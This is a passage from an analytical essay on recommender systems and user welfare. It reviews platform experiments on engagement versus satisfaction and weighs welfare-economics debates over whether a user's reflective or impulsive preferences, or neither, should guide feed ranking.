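Two surveys conducted through a Chinese community for software developers drew 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. 94% of respondents had hesitated over a recommendation, and 59% felt frustrated or felt they had wasted their time after spending a while on something that turned out not to interest them. 70% said they would eventually leave the platform if this kept happening. These answers suggest that unwanted consumption is common, at least among technically minded people. They are weaker evidence about who would leave, since people are often wrong about what they will do.

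Activity logs do not record regret, so the researchers looked for behaviour that might indicate tolerance. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted clicks on products that the user did not then buy, put in their cart or save as a favourite. On Kuaishou, they looked for users who watched a smaller share of a video than they usually did. On both platforms, users who did this more in one week were more likely to be less active the next.

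The Taobao result may have a simpler explanation. The researchers measured activity by total clicks, so someone in an unusually active week would tend to make many clicks that led to nothing, then click less the following week as they returned to normal.

Kuaishou's measure has a different weakness, which is that it compares how fully someone watches a video with their own average. Even someone who enjoyed every video would watch some less fully than average, and the measure would count those as tolerated. It would do the same for a tutorial that someone stopped halfway through because they had found their answer. It also fails to detect the hooked user in the session model, who may watch every unwanted video to the end.

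Zou and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. Its ranking model originally counted every click as a success. The researchers retrained two versions of the model to treat clicks differently when the person then watched less than usual. One version counted such a click as a failure, and the other counted it as a partial success. Over seven days, with 80,000 users in each test group, next-day retention rose by averages of 0.67% and 0.36% in two tests, while viewing time fell.

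The session model predicts shorter viewing and more return visits if a platform reduces overruns. Both changes could also result from replacing padded content, or from recommendations that suit people better in some other way. The experiment shows that viewing time and retention can move in opposite directions, but because the researchers did not measure satisfaction, it does not show which is closer to reflective utility.

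### Changing the ranking of a live feed

The tests at Kuaishou and Meta described earlier measured both use and satisfaction, and both rose when the platforms gave weight to survey answers. This is evidence against the view that a platform has to give up engagement to satisfy its users. However, a platform that had already maximized engagement could not have raised it further. The results therefore show that these platforms could still improve both, but not what would happen once they no longer could. Meta also gave only a modest boost to videos that its model predicted would match a user's interests, so other signals still largely determined the ranking.

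*Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for correcting bias in satisfaction data. Its developers added the method to Li and colleagues' questionnaire-trained system. In a seven-day test, this increased retention, viewing time and interactions such as likes, but as with *DrEM*, the satisfaction measures did not include survey answers.

A much longer experiment shows that content can be better by an outsider's standard without improving users' experience. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X. A browser extension applied one of five algorithms to their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election, or left the feeds unchanged for a control group. Some algorithms promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and others added credible news or posts likely to interest both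 Democrats and Republicans.

On average, the algorithms slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. They also lowered an index of how positively people rated their social media experiences by 0.038 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

The increase on X suggests that the platform's own ranking was not maximizing time spent, at least for these users on their computers. The extension did not affect phones, where most social media use takes place. The drop in reported experience came mainly from the algorithms that added news or challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the new posts may have replaced ones people found meaningful, or may have been unpleasant to read. In the models' terms, the reflective self may not have wanted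 the content the experiment promoted, which the researchers considered good for society.

Other researchers have ranked feeds by the user's own values, but over much shorter periods. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared pairs of feeds built from their own X timelines and tried to pick the one that reflected a value they held strongly. This tests whether people can recognize the value in the feed, but it doesn't test whether they are better off with it. *Alexandria* (2025) gave 257 X users ten minutes to re-rank their feeds by values they selected. Neither study could show whether people would keep using such a feed or still be glad of it months later.

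### From stated preferences to the models' quantities

A stated preference is an imperfect measure of what the reflective self gains. It is easy to say that you would ideally read about personal finance, and the answer may express an aspiration that reading the article does not satisfy. People may also give answers that make them look good. Agan and colleagues guarded against this by not telling participants that the study was about group bias. They asked 50 participants what they thought its purpose was, and none mentioned race.

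Ratings of single items also don't measure whether the user spent too long on the feed. Someone might want to see each of thirty tweets and still wish they had stopped after ten to go to bed. In the Twitter audit, these would count as thirty good recommendations, but in the session model the last twenty could reduce the user's utility.

None of these studies directly estimates moreishness, span or the choice weight. To estimate moreishness and span, researchers would need to know how long people stayed and how many of the items they had wanted. The Twitter audit took a fixed number of tweets from each timeline, and Khambatta and colleagues' participants read one article each, so neither shows how long people would choose to stay. Zou and colleagues' logs record what people watched but not what they wanted. Bao's estimates of the temptation horizon for short dramas come closer to what is needed,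 but they are for a different model.

Khambatta and colleagues' training data come closest to what is needed for the choice weight, because they include two ratings of the same articles. Suppose we treat "actually want to read" as the choice score and "ideally want to read" as the feedback score. Among people for whom the algorithms disagreed, these were the average ratings out of 100:

| Algorithm's pick | Actually want to read | Ideally want to read |
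|---|---|---|
| Actual preference | 57 | 50 |
| Ideal preference | 52 | 65 |

The ideal pick scores higher on the second question and lower on the first. If temptation influences ideal ratings less than actual ones, the ideal pick must be more enriching, by the rule derived earlier for ratings and choices. The size of the difference depends on r, the ratio of temptation's weight in actual ratings to its weight in ideal ones. The formula gives an advantage of about 34 points if r is 2, 24 points if r is 3, and 15 points if ideal ratings contain no temptation. We cannot determine r from the two sets of ratings.

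## Should the reflective self define welfare?

In the news experiment, people enjoyed one set of articles more but felt better off for having read the other. Deciding which set was better for them requires a standard of welfare, and dual-self models assume one from the start. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. Their model also gives each item a utility for the impulsive self, but this utility only determines whether the user continues. They leave it out of their welfare measure, S, and the finding that moreish content can make users worse off depends on this omission.

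### The case for the reflective standard

The impulsive self in the session model reacts to one item at a time and has no preference between a ten-minute visit and a two-hour one. A ranking of whole visits by the user's own preferences must therefore come from the reflective self. The reflective self is also the only one that considers later harms, such as being tired at work after scrolling until 2 a.m.

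After using a platform, people often side with their reflective self. Anwar and colleagues cite studies in which users regretted their time on content platforms and described long sessions of videos they considered mediocre. But hindsight is biased too, because people look back when they are still tired but no longer feel the enjoyment.

People also restrict themselves in advance, sometimes at a cost. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, cite evidence that shoppers buy tempting goods in small quantities even when larger ones are cheaper per unit, and that many students set themselves deadlines. Participants in the digital addiction experiment were willing to pay for a tool that limited their use.

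In *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein appeal to New Year's resolutions, asking how many people vow to smoke more. *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* found that people themselves favoured spontaneity about as often, and as strongly, as self-control. Someone who thinks they work too much, for example, might regret closing the app.

### Counting impulsive enjoyment

Someone laughing at their sixth comedy clip is having a good time, even if they meant to stop after two. Suppose each item gives the impulsive self enjoyment worth h on average, on the same scale as v and W. A broader measure of welfare is then

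S + h × T = v/(1 − q) + (h − W) × T.

If total value is constant, longer sessions lower this measure when h is less than W and raise it when h is greater than W. In the running example, with q = 0.5, v = 3 and W = 1, total value is 6:

| Moreishness (p) | Session length (T) | S alone | With h = 0.5 | With h = 1 | With h = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
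| 0.8 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

At h = 1.5 the inversion disappears, and the platform that maximizes engagement picks the best content the user will accept. Quitting even becomes a mistake at p = 0.9, where the user stays away because S would be −5, although the visit would be worth 11.5 with enjoyment counted.

It is hard to determine h because, in the session model, behaviour depends only on whether an item's utility to the impulsive self is positive, not on how large it is. Multiplying all these utilities by ten would leave every session unchanged, so a platform could defend any session length by assuming a large enough h. An item can also appeal to the impulsive self without being enjoyed, as when the party guest ate the chips almost without noticing.

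Enjoyment must also be counted consistently. Dinner with friends has its own immediate pleasures, and if W omits them, h has to exceed W plus their value. The value v may already include some enjoyment, and adding h to the wanted items would then count it twice. Adding h only to the overrun avoids this and gives the same threshold, because each extra item then contributes h − W.

Even a generous h does not remove every difference. The contented and hooked users both consume 5.25 items per visit, but S is 19.75 for the contented user and 1 for the hooked user. To make up the difference, the hooked user would need to get about 3.6 more units of enjoyment per item than the contented user, when the time an item takes is worth only 1 unit if spent elsewhere.

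### Is the reflective view the user's own?

A person may say they want fewer comedy clips because they feel guilty about watching them, or because the people around them look down on comedy. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes two opposing views of such cases. One is that a choice made in advance is the better guide to welfare because it does not trigger lapses of self-control. The other is that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance.

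Advance choices also depend on the state people are in when they make them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Likewise, a user may set next week's feed preferences differently when tired on Friday evening than on Saturday morning. Someone may also want to relax as a tired employee, keep up with the news as a citizen and put the phone away as a parent. None of these wishes is obviously impulsive, but the session model has only one v.

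Infante and colleagues raise the deeper objection that there may be no settled preference to discover. In another experiment they describe, students given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students offered a choice between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The framing seems irrelevant to the mug's worth, but that does not show which figure is right.

Infante and colleagues then imagine a cafeteria customer who picks cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. Even with perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control, he might find no decisive reason to prefer either, so he could follow the display without making any error of reasoning. They conclude that behavioural economists who try to recover people's "true" preferences are assuming that each person contains a perfectly rational agent, an assumption psychology does not support.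 Identifying this agent with system 2 does not help, because slow, deliberate thinking need not produce complete and consistent preferences.

Kleinberg and colleagues can answer part of this, since they use the term "system 2" without relying on its psychology. But they still assume that an item has a definite average value to the user, and that there is a definite point at which the user has had enough. If asking a survey question creates the preference it is meant to measure, a platform that asks a different question may get a different value for the same item.

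*The econ within or the econ above* defends correcting people's preferences. It bases the corrections on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) and argues that this requires no inner rational agent. This answers the psychological objection, but there may be more than one way to reconcile conflicting attitudes. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity.

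### Ranking only where choices agree

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches that assume true preferences do not vary with context from approaches that defer to people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel take the second approach. They separate the options from the conditions under which someone chooses, such as the time of day or how a menu presents them. Their criterion ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available under any condition that counts as relevant to welfare. They prove that such rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can rank more pairs of options without overruling some of the person's choices.

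Consider the user who gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 when choosing in the evening, and suppose that only enrichment counts when the same user chooses in advance:

| Item | Enrichment (e) | Temptation (m) | Score in advance | Score in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lawrence of Arabia* | 10 | −4 | 10 | −0.5 |
| *MythBusters* | 6 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Cat videos | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4.75 |
| Dull trailer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

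The criterion cannot rank the first three items against each other, because each pair changes order between the two columns. It does rank *MythBusters* and the cat videos above the trailer. A recommender that followed it could drop the trailer when either of those is available, but would have no grounds for preferring a ranking by enrichment to one by clicks. The inversion between the two rankings would remain, but it would no longer show that ranking by clicks harms the user.

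The padded tutorials, by contrast, involve no impulse, so a user who knew what both versions contained would choose the concise one at any time of day. The platform's preference for the padded version therefore fails both this test and the reflective one.

The criterion also needs data on choices made under different conditions. If a platform records only what users click in the evening, it can't detect conflicts with their choices at other times, and the criterion reduces to revealed preference.

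Long delays make the criterion less useful. It must allow for any choice the person might make through a series of daily decisions, each of which present bias can affect. Suppose β is 0.95, each day is a separate period and there is no other discounting. By Bernheim and Rangel's formula, a benefit 30 days away must be worth nearly five times as much as one today before the criterion ranks it higher. The criterion would therefore give a recommender little guidance on how to weigh tonight's scrolling against next month's exam.

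Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to narrow the criterion by excluding some choices, such as those made when the person was confused or manipulated. Excluding all evening choices restores the reflective standard, and excluding all advance choices restores revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel want analysts to justify any exclusion by objective criteria where possible, but they acknowledge that patterns of choice alone cannot settle which moment to trust. Infante and colleagues respond that the criterion is unhelpful without exclusions, and that adding exclusions makes it another attempt to purify preferences.

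### One person who finds resisting costly

Gul and Pesendorfer see no conflict between two selves. In their account, someone who commits never to smoke, and then smokes when unexpectedly offered cigarettes, has not changed their preferences. They prefer not to have cigarettes available, but prefer to smoke when they do. The same choices can often fit either this account or a dual-self model. Fudenberg and Levine note that the basic version of their dual-self model is consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms.

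The two accounts can still imply different judgments about welfare. In the earlier example of salad and very tempting chips, the diner would give up 3 units in the morning to have the chips taken off the lunch menu. At the table, the same diner prefers the chips and would refuse to have them removed. On Gul and Pesendorfer's view, removing the chips is an improvement if the diner chooses it in the morning and a loss if someone imposes it at the table.

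Gul and Pesendorfer object to economists who judge policies only by the preferences a person had at the start. One such calculation finds that smokers would benefit from high cigarette taxes, although they might vote against them. Gul and Pesendorfer consider a model wrong if it implies that people should want a policy they reject.

A recommender built on this view would offer to remove tempting content before a session begins and would follow the user's choice. It would also account for tempting items that the user never clicks, because resisting them takes effort, which the session model leaves out.

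This approach is weakest for naive users, who turn down the filter because they don't expect to need it. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's standard, the refusal is correct. A defender of the reflective standard would say that the refusal rests on a false prediction, and that these users might have accepted the filter if they had known how long they would stay.

### Whatever the user wishes to optimize

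Anwar and colleagues don't take a side. They define enrichment as whatever users genuinely wish to optimize, whether that is their stated preferences, their long-term benefit or something else they value. Their theorem about the greedy policy holds in each case. A recommender could in principle optimize for learning with one user and laughter with another.

Their method for estimating enrichment is less neutral, because it assumes that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do. Suppose a user wants nothing from the platform but fun, and chooses accordingly, but gives high ratings to lectures out of a sense of duty. Fun is then this user's enrichment and duty is what distorts their ratings. Let the choice weight be 0.75 and the feedback weight 0.25, and suppose the platform assumes the reverse:

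| Item | True enrichment (fun) | Pull of duty | Choice score | Feedback score | Estimated enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy clip | 8 | 2 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Lecture | 2 | 8 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 8 |

The platform classifies the lecture as enriching and the comedy as a temptation, and it recommends what the user feels they ought to like. The definition lets the user set the standard, but the estimate uses whatever people say when they rate things as that standard.

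### Who decides which behaviour is impulsive?

Estimates like this one give a platform considerable power, because if it can classify a click as impulsive, it can overrule the click in the user's name. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that inferences about moreishness rest partly on a designer's intuition, and that people differ in what tempts them. A platform that treated all celebrity gossip as junk would be wrong about users who value it. A company might also classify leaving for a competitor as impulsive because doing so serves its own interests.

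A common reply is that someone has to decide. In Thaler and Sunstein's version of the cafeteria example, the director must put some food at the front, and the arrangement affects what people eat, so the director cannot avoid influencing customers. A recommender must likewise put something first, and ranking by engagement favours items that get quick reactions. This is a good argument against regarding click-based ranking as neutral, but it does not show that the director knows what customers would want on reflection, or that they have such a preference.

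Thaler and Sunstein say they aim to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) argues that they switch between two readings of this phrase. One covers many cases but no longer rules out paternalism, while the other gives real meaning to the claim that people want the choices they are nudged towards but applies to far fewer cases. Sunstein replies that many cases clearly meet the standard, and cites evidence from numerous countries that people want nudges towards healthy lifestyles. For harder cases, he suggests investigating people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people choose when they must choose actively. Sugden (2017) maintains the original criticism. Even if people approve of healthy nudges in general, a platform could not infer from this which of a user's clicks to discount.

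Platforms could let users choose the standard themselves, for example with a slider between "what I click" and "what I say I want". This would remove much of the guesswork and allow for differences between people. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that choosing among choice situations is itself a choice situation, with its own conditions. A user may set the slider differently at breakfast and at midnight, and many users may never change the default. The platform also still decides when a change takes effect. Delaying changes until the next day gives the breakfast setting more authority, while applying them at once allows the midnight setting to override it.

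Infante and colleagues suggest that we stop searching for true preferences and instead judge arrangements by the opportunities they offer, a criterion Sugden proposed in 2004. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. A platform that followed this advice would offer several kinds of feed and let users switch at any time, without scoring the results. It would have no reason to leave out a tempting item, since an extra item only adds to what users can choose. It could also offer a lock that users set in advance, but it would have to decide whether to honour a later request to undo it.
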